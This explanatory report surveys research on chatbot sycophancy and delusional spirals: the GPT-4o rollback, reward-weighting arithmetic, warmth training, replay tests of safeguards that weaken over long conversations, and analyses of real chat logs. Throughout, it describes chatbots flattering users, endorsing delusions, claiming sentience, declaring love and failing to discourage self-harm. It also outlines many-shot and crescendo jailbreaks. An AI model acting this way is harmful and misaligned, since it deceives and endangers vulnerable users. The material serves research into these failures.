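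After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat personality, reliability and deception as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the user trial looks good.

### How a small change of weight can tip the balance

An invented example shows how several harmless-looking changes can add up to a flatterer. Suppose that a user presents a weak business plan and the model can give one of two replies. The accurate reply points out the weakness. It scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user approval. The flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the total scores are

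accurate: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The two are equal when 0.7w = 0.2, which makes w about 0.29. Training favours the flattering reply over the accurate one only when w is above that.

| Weight on approval | Accurate reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.740 | 0.645 |
| 0.25 | 0.700 | 0.675 |
| 0.35 | 0.660 | 0.705 |

If two changes to the training each raise the effective weight by 0.1 from a starting point of 0.15, either one alone brings it to 0.25, and the accurate reply still scores higher. Both together bring it to 0.35, and the accurate reply scores lower. This would fit OpenAI's report that each of its changes had looked beneficial separately. The difference in scores is then only 0.045, but reinforcement learning keeps pushing the model towards whichever reply scores higher, so its behaviour can change much more than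 the scores do.

The tipping point also depends on the subject. It equals the accurate reply's lead on the main reward divided by the sum of that lead and the flattering reply's lead on approval, which here is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5). When an answer can be looked up, the main reward should penalise a wrong reply heavily, so the tipping point is high. When the user brings a private theory of physics or a grievance against his brother, the main reward may barely differ between the two replies. If the accurate reply's lead is 0.05 instead of 0.2, the flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds about 0.09. A model could therefore keep answering mathematics questions correctly while flattering people about the subjects that came up in the reported cases, and a test made up of mathematics questions would not detect the flattery.

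OpenAI uses many reward signals and did not disclose their weights in either post, so the example can't show how close GPT-4o was to such a point. The example also assumes that users prefer flattery.

### Do people reward agreement?

Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train models to be helpful, in which people chose the better of two replies. The researchers described each pair by 23 features and estimated how well each feature predicted the choice. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors that a reply would be chosen. People also tended to prefer truthful replies, so agreement and truthfulness conflict only when the user is wrong.

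*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 re-analysis of three preference datasets, including Anthropic's, has since narrowed the claim by taking account of whether the user deserved agreement. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often came where agreement was appropriate. The pressure to agree seems to vary with the subject, how open the user is, and the instructions given to the people choosing between replies, rather than reflecting a uniform preference for flattery. This leaves OpenAI's explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the ratings in the April update came from ChatGPT users judging their own conversations, and none of the three datasets consists of such ratings.

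*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models approve of what users have done or plan to do. The researchers gave 11,587 prompts to eleven models from seven developers and used a language model to judge whether each reply endorsed the user's action. Two thousand of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and the researchers used only posts whose writers the forum's users had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases. They also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful or dishonest acts, including forging a former supervisor's signature.

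The paper's headline figure is that models endorse users' actions 49 per cent more often than people do, which seems to mean 49 percentage points. For ordinary advice questions, the human endorsement rate was 39 per cent, and the paper labels each model by its difference from that rate. The rates exclude replies that neither explicitly approved nor disapproved, which left only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions for the typical model. When the models took a position, they were clearly more likely than people to approve, but they often didn't take one.

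The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds of live chat. Those who chatted with the agreeable model were 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right, and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

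The participants' opinions of the replies matter for training. Across the experiments, they rated the agreeable ones roughly 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were more inclined to use the model again, by 13 per cent in the live chat. Many described the agreeable model as "objective" or "fair", which suggests they didn't recognise the flattery and so were unlikely to mark it down. OpenAI's trial of HH had also found higher approval and more frequent returns. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites further experiments in which people trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased.

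These are intentions that people in the United States stated after one short conversation. The experiments compared approval with disapproval and included no neutral reply. The preference was also modest, at 0.46 points on a seven-point scale in the live chat, or about 8 per cent of the scale's range. With an approval lead of that size, the tipping point in the invented example would rise from 0.29 to roughly 0.72. A preference this weak would seldom overturn a main reward that clearly penalised flattery. But if the main reward favoured the less flattering reply by only 0.02, the tipping point would be about 0.21. On these numbers, a weak main reward is at least as dangerous as a strong preference for flattery.

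### Training for warmth

A model can also become sycophantic even if its training uses no approval score. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote replies from real chatbot conversations in a friendlier style, aiming to keep the content the same. They trained five models, including a version of GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. They then tested the original and the warm models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, using questions with checkable answers.

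The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models, by 7.4 percentage points on average and 8.6 points on medical questions. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average increase on any of the four tests.) The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad.

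Extra training alone evidently didn't cause the damage. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The researchers acknowledge that the cold and warm texts may have differed in more than warmth. Shorter replies didn't account for the damage either, since the average gap was still 7 points after a correction for length.

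Ibrahim and colleagues also ran standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest did worse on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Developers commonly rely on these tests, and a company that used no others would have had no warning of the problem.

Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies separately from their content. Agreement made a significant difference to how right the participants felt, but a warm tone did not. A model trained on warm language seems to pick up agreement along with it, perhaps because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other. According to OpenAI's first post, the April update included adjustments meant to improve the model's default personality. Those adjustments may have contributed to the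 sycophancy alongside the thumbs-up data, though neither post gives enough detail to tell.

### Why GPT-4o was hard to retire

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. After an outcry, OpenAI soon restored paying subscribers' access to GPT-4o, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. Paying customers now wanted the same agreeableness that users had rewarded with the thumbs-up button.

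The commercial pressure continued. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates how many people liked it, because only subscribers could use the restored model, and they had to select it. OpenAI also said that customers' fondness for GPT-4o's warmth had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust a model's warmth and enthusiasm. A company that offers such a control should check whether accuracy changes with it, given the findings of Ibrahim and colleagues.

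Business customers kept GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, and outside developers could continue using it in their products, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Days before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own substitutes.

### Did the April update cause the reported cases?

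The dates of the four best-documented cases of users losing touch with reality do not fit the period when HH, OpenAI's flattering model, was in use. That period lasted only about five days, from 24 April until the rollback finished around 29 April. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a briefing on sycophancy at OpenAI that starts from the Times article about Eugene Torres, treats the model's release and users' delusions side by side.

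| User | When the troubling replies came | Relation to the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | From late autumn 2024, according to his parents' complaint | He died on 11 April, almost two weeks before it |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | Markedly delusional chats from May 2025 | After it, though he was already using ChatGPT |
| Eugene Torres | From May 2025, when he asked about the simulation theory | After it |
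| Allan Brooks | From 6 May 2025 | The conversation began about a week after it |

The April update cannot explain Raine's case. There is a small chance that it affected Torres, because *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* says that weeks of conversation led up to his belief in May, and a few of those days could have fallen in late April. Soelberg may also have talked to HH. ChatGPT's stored notes could in principle have carried something from those days into later chats. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a general effect.

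As early as March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received many puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. According to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary written soon after the withdrawal, ChatGPT had been reinforcing some people's delusions for a while before the update made matters much worse.

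Brooks and Torres probably talked to a model that OpenAI's own chief executive considered too flattering, even though the worst version, HH, was gone. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to a version from late March that employees called GG. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the model's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Raine may also have used GG in his last days, but by his parents' account the harmful replies started months before its release.

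The cause of GG's sycophancy is less clear. OpenAI's second post presents the thumbs-up data as an additional reward signal introduced with the April update. If so, the data can't explain why a version from March was sycophantic. But the first post describes such ratings as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models. The two accounts could both be true if OpenAI used the ratings in some other way before April, but neither post says so.

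OpenAI's training cannot be the whole explanation. Nearly all the early reported cases involved ChatGPT, but it was also the most widely used chatbot, so most cases would probably have involved it even if all chatbots had been equally risky. Cheng and colleagues found models from seven developers too ready to approve. In the Times reporters' replay test, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini also carried on with Brooks's delusion.

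## Why safeguards weaken as a conversation grows

In *Helping people when they need it most*, a post from 26 August 2025 about ChatGPT users in acute distress, OpenAI said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly give the number of a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have ruled out.

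When OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, it did not say how many messages this takes, how often it happens, which models are affected or why. It described a separate problem with its classifiers, which sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through content they should have blocked. On OpenAI's account, then, the weakness in long conversations is in the model that writes the replies, and stricter classifiers could at best catch some of what it gets wrong.

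Other developers have addressed the subject indirectly, through their choice of safety tests. *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, by Nicholls and colleagues, reports that Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.5 for encouraging delusions and claimed a marked improvement over the previous generation. Anthropic has also run safety tests in which the model continues an existing conversation. Google's safety documentation for Gemini 3 Pro, according to the same paper, concentrated on catastrophic risks rather than psychological harm to individual users. Outside researchers have since measured the effects of a long conversation history.

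### Eighteen people's conversations, replayed

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses real chats from 18 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The full collection has 391,562 messages, and GPT-4o wrote about nine in ten of the chatbot replies. The researchers looked for stretches of up to twenty messages in which the chatbot had shown one of sixteen behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient, declaring love, or discouraging self-harm. Software proposed candidates and eight people checked them, which produced 589 different histories.

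They then ran a replay test on 18 model configurations. The model under test receives the user's opening message and writes a reply. The researchers score that reply, replace it with the original chatbot's reply, add the user's next message and ask for another reply. The tested model therefore never reads its own previous answers. Twenty messages yield about ten replies to score. An LLM judge, GPT-5.1, rates each reply from 0 to 10 for how clearly it shows the behaviour in question, and a cut-off converts the rating to a yes or no. A model's result is the share of its replies rated yes.

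The judge, GPT-5.1, is usable but rough. It agreed with the majority of human labellers on about 80 per cent of the messages they had also labelled. Its kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.51. (The paper's main text gives 0.57, but the appendix gives 0.51 for the judge the researchers actually used.) Errors by the judge could therefore explain a difference of two or three points between models, but are unlikely to explain a difference of thirty.

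To measure the effect of length, the researchers put up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each excerpt and changed nothing else. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 per cent of its replies without the extra messages and in 41.1 per cent with 350 of them. The abstract doesn't name the model, but it is almost certainly GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. The paper's results on conversation length are for GPT-5.4, and it discouraged self-harm 70.0 per cent of the time in the main test, which matches the 30.0 per cent failure rate.

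That is about eleven more failures in every hundred replies, from one of the best performers in the study, and it is the closest thing there is to a measurement of OpenAI's example. But the self-harm test is small, with forty stretches of conversation from six people. A stretch counts at a depth of 350 only if 350 messages came before it, so the second figure is based on a subset of the conversations behind the first, possibly the more troubled ones. For delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, the researchers also plotted results for a fixed set of conversations, but they did not do this for self-harm.

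A long history also differs from a short one in more than length, because it contains more of the original chatbot's bad replies. To separate the two, the researchers fitted an equation for each category of behaviour:

y = α + β₁(N / 100) + β₂(p / 0.1) + ε

Here y is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, N is the number of added messages, and p is the share of the chatbot's earlier replies that showed it. The constant α is the starting level, and ε is what the equation doesn't explain. The coefficient β₁ estimates how much the probability of the behaviour changes with 100 more messages when p stays the same.

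| Category | Change with 100 more messages |
|---|---|
| Relationship (romance, friendship, claims of a unique bond) | About 6 points more |
| Delusional (endorsing delusions, claiming sentience or impossible abilities) | About 4 points more |
| Discouraging harm | About 4 points less |
| Sycophancy | No clear effect |
| Facilitating harm | No clear effect |

GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6 per cent of its replies in the main test. If the rate kept rising by four points per 100 messages, 350 extra messages would add 14 points and nearly double it. This linear trend should not be extended to the thousands of messages in a case like Allan Brooks's, because the rate would eventually exceed 100 per cent.

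The result for sycophancy is surprising, because sycophancy has taken much of the blame for these cases. One possible reason is that the praise is there from the start. In the stretches of conversation chosen for positive affirmation, GPT-5.4 affirmed the user in 61.7 per cent of its replies without any added history, though some of that was harmless, such as congratulating someone on thirty days without drink or drugs. ChatGPT also began flattering Brooks on the first evening. The chatbot does seem to become more likely to make claims about itself, the world and its bond with the user as a conversation grows.

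### Newer and larger models

The companies can be compared on the main test, which used no added history. The figures below are percentages of replies, and the last row is for the replies the 18 people originally received.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 35.2 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.2 | 14.3 | 69.1 |
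| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 58.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.4 | 28.1 | 14.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Original replies | 85.4 | 90.8 | 28.0 |

Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, while the later GPT-5.4 almost never did. There is no reason to expect steady improvement, because each release goes through a new round of training with its own aims. The April 2025 update had already shown that a change can please users while making replies less safe.

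The effect of model size is more puzzling. Claude Opus, a much larger model than Claude Haiku, expressed romantic interest three times as often, and the full GPT-5.4 did so more often than its Mini version. Moore and colleagues include pairs of replies that suggest why. When one user reminded the chatbot of a promise to make it feel things, GPT-5.4 Mini answered that it had no feelings in the human sense, while GPT-5.4 answered, in character, that the user had made it feel what it is to be reset. Larger models are generally better at picking up a style and a story from the preceding text, and in these conversations that skill may work against the user.

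A model can also score low on endorsing delusions because it does little to either encourage or discourage users. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model in the table, rarely endorsed a delusion, but it discouraged self-harm in fewer than 6% of replies. It would be a mistake to rank it above Gemini 3.1 Pro because of the first column.

Extra "reasoning", in which a model writes out its working before it replies, didn't help much either. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour fell by 2.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

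### Models that do better with a longer history

Nicholls and colleagues found that some models get safer as a conversation grows while others get worse, so long histories do not simply wear safeguards down. In a conversation with GPT-5 Instant that ran to 116 turns, or about 30,000 word fragments, one of the researchers played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be becoming conscious and was helping Lee keep a log of evidence.

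The researchers gave five other models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns, or all of it. They then sent each model test messages in which Lee, for example, wanted to stop his medication or cut off his family. People rated the replies from 0 to 3 on several kinds of risky and protective behaviour.

GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 and then 2.12 as the history grew. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast already behaved poorly at the start, scoring 1.65, and its increase was not statistically clear. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became more protective. With 50 turns of history, GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 and Claude's from 1.96 to 2.79.

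With no history, GPT-5.2 took Lee's talk of administrator rights over reality as a metaphor and offered to help him turn it into a creative manifesto, which is a fair reading of one strange message. After 50 turns, the earlier messages had ruled out that reading, and GPT-5.2 refused to help him design experiments on reality and told him that his interpretations were becoming fixed. Whether a model goes along with the earlier conversation or treats it as evidence about the user seems to depend on its training.

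As Gemini's safeguards weakened, it still expressed some concern for Lee, but in terms of his delusion. It urged him to stay on his mood stabilisers, saying they protected his ability to catalogue glitches, and when he described suicide as a graduation, it objected that he would go offline. Such an argument holds only as long as Lee accepts Gemini's account of how the simulation works.

These results come from one invented user and one reply per test message. The raters did not know which model had written each reply, but they knew how much history the model had received, which could have biased their scores.

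*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which each model's earlier answers stayed in the conversation. In late 2025, fifteen models each received the same thirty messages, one for each day of an imagined month. The user starts out tired and worried about online privacy and ends up psychotic, and his suspicions come to include the chatbot. Four psychology students judged on which day each model began to treat the conversation as a possible mental-health problem.

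| Models | First clinical framing | Days with advice to step back from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | Days 3 to 6 | 23 to 28 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, GPT-5.1 Thinking | Days 7 and 14 | None |
| Claude Opus 3, 4 and 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Days 21 to 26 | 0 to 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Never | None |

The paper's four trajectories describe four ways of going wrong, and they don't quite match these rows. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model in one of them, because it reacted too soon. By its third message it was telling the user to stop talking to it, although he had mentioned only stress, advertisements that seemed suspiciously relevant, and a bad night spent thinking about being watched. The GPT-5.1 models recognised the illness but kept presenting themselves as his helper. The late group wavered,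 and the four that never changed course became more emotionally supportive as he deteriorated.

Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 3, behaved much as in OpenAI's example. Each mentioned professional help once, on day 3, and never again. The script can't show that conversation length was responsible, though, because the user's condition worsens as the messages add up. A model that reacts on day 22 may do so because it has received 22 messages or because the later ones show more obvious symptoms.

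The studies seem to disagree about OpenAI's recent models, since GPT-5.2 improved with context in the test by Nicholls and colleagues and GPT-5.4 deteriorated in *DelusionEval*. The models are different versions, but conversation length may also explain the results. GPT-5.2 made its whole gain between no history and 50 turns and then levelled off, while Claude slipped back slightly, to 2.47, when given all 116. *DelusionEval* started with replies that mostly had some history already, then added as many as 400 messages. Perhaps the first few dozen turns help a well-trained model recognise what is happening, and the next few hundred weaken its safeguards. Neither study tested this by running one model on the same conversations across the full range of lengths.

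### The product and the bare model

Nicholls and Moore both ran their tests through the API, which lets outside software send text to a model without going through the ChatGPT website or app. Researchers like the API because a program can use it to send thousands of messages overnight. The people in the reported cases, however, used the website or app.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5, each on the ChatGPT website and through the API. Another model played the user, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT one at a time. The study ran fourteen opening situations in these four set-ups, with twenty replies per conversation.

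GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, where it referred the user to outside help forty times as often. For GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the website did worse. Because OpenAI provides these API versions so that people can evaluate the chat models, the underlying model was presumably the same, and the differences may come from hidden instructions or filters in the product. The assistants' grades agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours, but the main results held whichever grader the researchers used, including GPT-5.

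On the website, GPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o, which supports OpenAI's claim that it improved the model there. Both models referred users to help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth reply.

Kirgis and colleagues also tested one API version twice, two months apart, and its behaviour reversed. Each score in these studies reflects how a model behaved in a particular month, and someone who repeats the test under the same model name may be testing a different system.

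### What a replay leaves out

When Moore and colleagues replayed the histories to GPT-4o, it showed delusional behaviour in 50.3 per cent of its replies, against 86.2 per cent in the original transcripts, most of which GPT-4o had written. Part of the gap arises because the researchers had picked stretches in which the chatbot behaved badly, so a replay would show less bad behaviour by chance alone. But Moore and colleagues suspect that some of the gap is real, because the original product had hidden instructions, stored memories and other versions of GPT-4o that a replay does not reproduce. If so, replay tests make chatbots look safer than they are. The comparison by Kirgis and colleagues points the other way for GPT-4o, which behaved worse outside the product, and nobody yet knows which error is larger.

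None of these studies tested memory, the chatbot feature most likely to carry a delusion from one conversation into another days later. Replaying conversations through the API leaves memory out. Kirgis and colleagues excluded it for a sound reason, using ChatGPT's temporary chats so that one conversation could not affect the next.

In a replay, GPT-5.4 also has to continue from replies that GPT-4o wrote, and the API doesn't indicate that they came from another model. If GPT-5.4 had written its own replies from the start, it might have objected at the second message and never reached the twentieth. A replay therefore measures how well a model gets out of a bad conversation, but gives little evidence of how often it would get into one. Users created the same situation when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, because anyone who continued an old chat was giving GPT-5 a conversation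 that contained GPT-4o's replies.

The sample of eighteen people is also very small, and each contributed between 3 and 99 stretches of conversation. The main comparisons between models kept the same direction when the researchers left out each person in turn. But everyone in the collection had come to harm, so the study can't show what a long history does when the user is well, which is far more common. A smaller worry is that the anonymisation software sometimes replaced people's names with full names and professional titles, which might have signalled to a model that it was being tested.

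### What might cause the weakening

None of these researchers could see how the companies trained their models, so they had to infer causes from the models' behaviour. There are four proposed explanations, and more than one may be right.

The simplest explanation is that models are trained on short exchanges. Sterna and colleagues repeat the criticism that developers often train and test guardrails on isolated messages, such as a single cry for help, and grade a single reply. This training makes good replies more likely in similar contexts. A model would then have learned how to respond when "I don't want to be here any more" opens a conversation, but would have to generalise to the same sentence after three hundred messages about a shared cosmic mission. This explanation fits OpenAI's description well, but it is very hard for outsiders to test because they would need two otherwise identical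 models, one trained on short conversations and one on long ones.

Another explanation is that the company's instructions lose influence as the conversation grows. Their shrinking share of the context is weak evidence for this, because a model weighs the parts of its context by relevance, not length. Nicholls and colleagues added no instructions of their own when they tested GPT-4o and Gemini, and both models still deteriorated. Fading instructions may well make the problem worse in products, but safeguards can weaken even when there are no such instructions to fade.

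#### Consistency with earlier replies

A model also tends to stay consistent with its own earlier replies, which are part of its context. Security researchers exploit this tendency. In "many-shot jailbreaking", they fill the context with examples of a model complying with requests it should refuse, and the more examples they include, the more likely the model is to comply. In a "crescendo" attack, they begin with innocent requests and use each answer to obtain a slightly more harmful one. Nicholls and colleagues point out that a person with a growing delusion could have the same effect on a model without meaning to.

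In the equation in *DelusionEval*, p stands for earlier chatbot replies that show the same behaviour. Length still mattered with p held constant, so imitation of those replies can't fully explain the effect of length. However, the equation doesn't control for the user's messages, which may be growing stranger too.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* that the effect of context extends well beyond delusions. They asked a model a question, gave it something to do, and asked the question again. In the notation of this report's first section, they compared P(answer | question) with P(answer | question, context). "Belief" here means the answer the model gives.

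After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and borderline requests, GPT-5 changed its answer in 54.7 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9 per cent. When the other model tried to persuade it with facts, GPT-5 changed its answer in 72.7 per cent of cases. Reading had a weaker effect. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its answers on political questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5 per cent. After doing its own web research, GPT-5 changed only 1.7 per cent, which suggests that its answers don't just vary at random each time it is asked.

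The models' stated answers shifted early and then settled, but their choices of action, such as which tool to use for a task, kept changing as the debate continued. Checking only a model's stated opinions could therefore miss part of the drift.

Geng and colleagues also tried to find out which parts of a text change the models' answers. When they blanked out the sentences most relevant to a question, the answers shifted about as much as before, with no consistent pattern. They conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than particular statements in it, but their figures don't fully support this. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90 per cent of its answers after reading the whole text, 90 per cent with the 200 most relevant sentences blanked out, and 90 per cent when it read only the 50 most relevant sentences. Either the framing or the statements alone seem to be enough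 to change its answers. The researchers say the mechanism remains unclear.

These shifts can also make a model safer. For the borderline requests, the researchers chose cases where one model complied and the other refused. Claude's refusals tended to convince its opponent that the request was harmful, so some of the changes in GPT-5's answers were presumably towards caution. This agrees with the finding that the same history made GPT-4o riskier and GPT-5.2 safer.

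#### Drift into a role

Finally, the model may start playing a character. In the text, a chatbot with a name, a way of speaking and a shared history with the user is a character, and characters in stories about awakening machines do not suggest psychiatric help. When Nicholls and colleagues asked GPT-4o about its consciousness with no conversation history, it said it had none, but after 116 turns as Anima it called itself "an emergent mind".

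Safeguards may weaken because the model treats the conversation as fiction. This explanation has the most direct evidence, because some models write out their reasoning. In *DelusionEval*, Qwen3.5-397B frequently classed a conversation as creative writing or role-play and concluded that its safety rules allowed it to continue. In one case, the user planned to travel the world telling people about the chatbot's birth. The model wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story it was alive through her love. The reply she would have received was entirely in character. Written reasoning is not a reliable record of how a model arrives at its answer, but in this case it matches the reply.

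A chatbot can fall into a role without a long conversation. Grok 4.1 Fast did so on the first message when that message sounded enough like fiction. When researchers asked it, with no conversation history, whether it returned the user's love, it said that it had no emotions. When they added the name Anima and a few shared discoveries to the same question, it declared its love. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) found a related effect in smaller open models, which stopped intervening over a user's distress when it was expressed as part of a delusion. Long conversations may weaken safeguards partly by gradually adding such cues until the text reads like a story.

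*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), an earlier study of real logs by several of the *DelusionEval* researchers, found declarations of love and claims of sentience much more often in longer conversations. This may be because safeguards against them weaken over many turns, or because people keep talking for longer to a chatbot that says it loves them.

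## How user and chatbot strengthen a false belief together

If a chatbot agrees with a user's strange remark and this makes the user more certain, the user's next remark is likely to be stranger. Psychiatrists call the human version of this folie à deux, in which two people in close contact come to share a delusion. It is hard to tell from a transcript whether a chatbot and its user do the same. The user's messages may get stranger because of the replies, or because the user is falling ill and would have written much the same to anyone.

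### Nineteen people's logs

Most of the evidence from real conversations comes from one collection, which *DelusionEval* later used for its replay tests. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, which 19 users or their families gave to the researchers. They came through a survey, journalists, or the Human Line Project, the support group that Étienne Brisson founded. About four in five of the chats were with GPT-4o.

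In nine of the logs the user and the chatbot developed a pseudoscientific theory, and in nine they discussed whether the chatbot was sentient. One participant, who was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character and fell in love with it after it produced love letters. Another showed the chatbot articles that contradicted its claims to be awakening. The chatbot dismissed the articles and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. One participant died by suicide while messaging.

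The researchers read samples of every log and drew up 28 codes, which are yes-or-no labels for single messages, such as "the chatbot claims to have feelings". They then had an LLM judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, label the whole collection. For each code, Gemini received a message and the three before it, and rated from 0 to 10 how well the message matched the code. Most codes required a rating of at least 7 to count as a yes. The rest, including all those about harm, required at least 9.

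To check the labels, the researchers coded 560 messages themselves, with three people coding each message without seeing Gemini's answers. Kappa was 0.61 for their agreement with one another and 0.57 for Gemini's agreement with their majority. When the two disagreed, Gemini had usually found a match where the majority had not. Among the 280 messages drawn at random, Gemini found a match in 49 and the majority in 25. The published shares are therefore probably too high, by an amount that varies by code.

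| Code | Average share of messages | Gemini's matches that the human majority confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
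| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| User expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 9 of 12 |

Each share is a share of either chatbot messages or user messages, depending on which the code applies to. The researchers averaged the 19 participants' individual shares because three people account for more than half of all the messages and would otherwise have dominated the results.

The figure for grand significance looks unreliable, unlike the one for claims of sentience. The human coders hardly agreed on what counts as grand significance, so the problem may be the definition as much as Gemini.

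*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* gives the overall share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic as more than 80 per cent in one place and more than 70 per cent in another. The researchers' later summary of the paper uses the lower figure. Even the lower figure includes replies that simply restate what the user has said, as a good listener might, and none of the codes used to label messages records whether the user deserved the praise.

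Chatbot messages were labeled as endorsing a delusion about twice as often as user messages. This may be partly because chatbot replies tend to be much longer, as in Allan Brooks's chats, and a single sentence is enough for the label. The difference therefore doesn't establish that the chatbots were leading.

### Affection and long conversations

The previous section left open why declarations of love and claims of sentience are more frequent in longer conversations. The researchers fitted an equation for each code:

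log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁c + β₂f + ε

Here c is 1 if a message carries the code and 0 if it doesn't, f is the fraction of the conversation already completed, and ε is what the equation leaves unexplained. When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. When the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest was on average more than 50 per cent longer.

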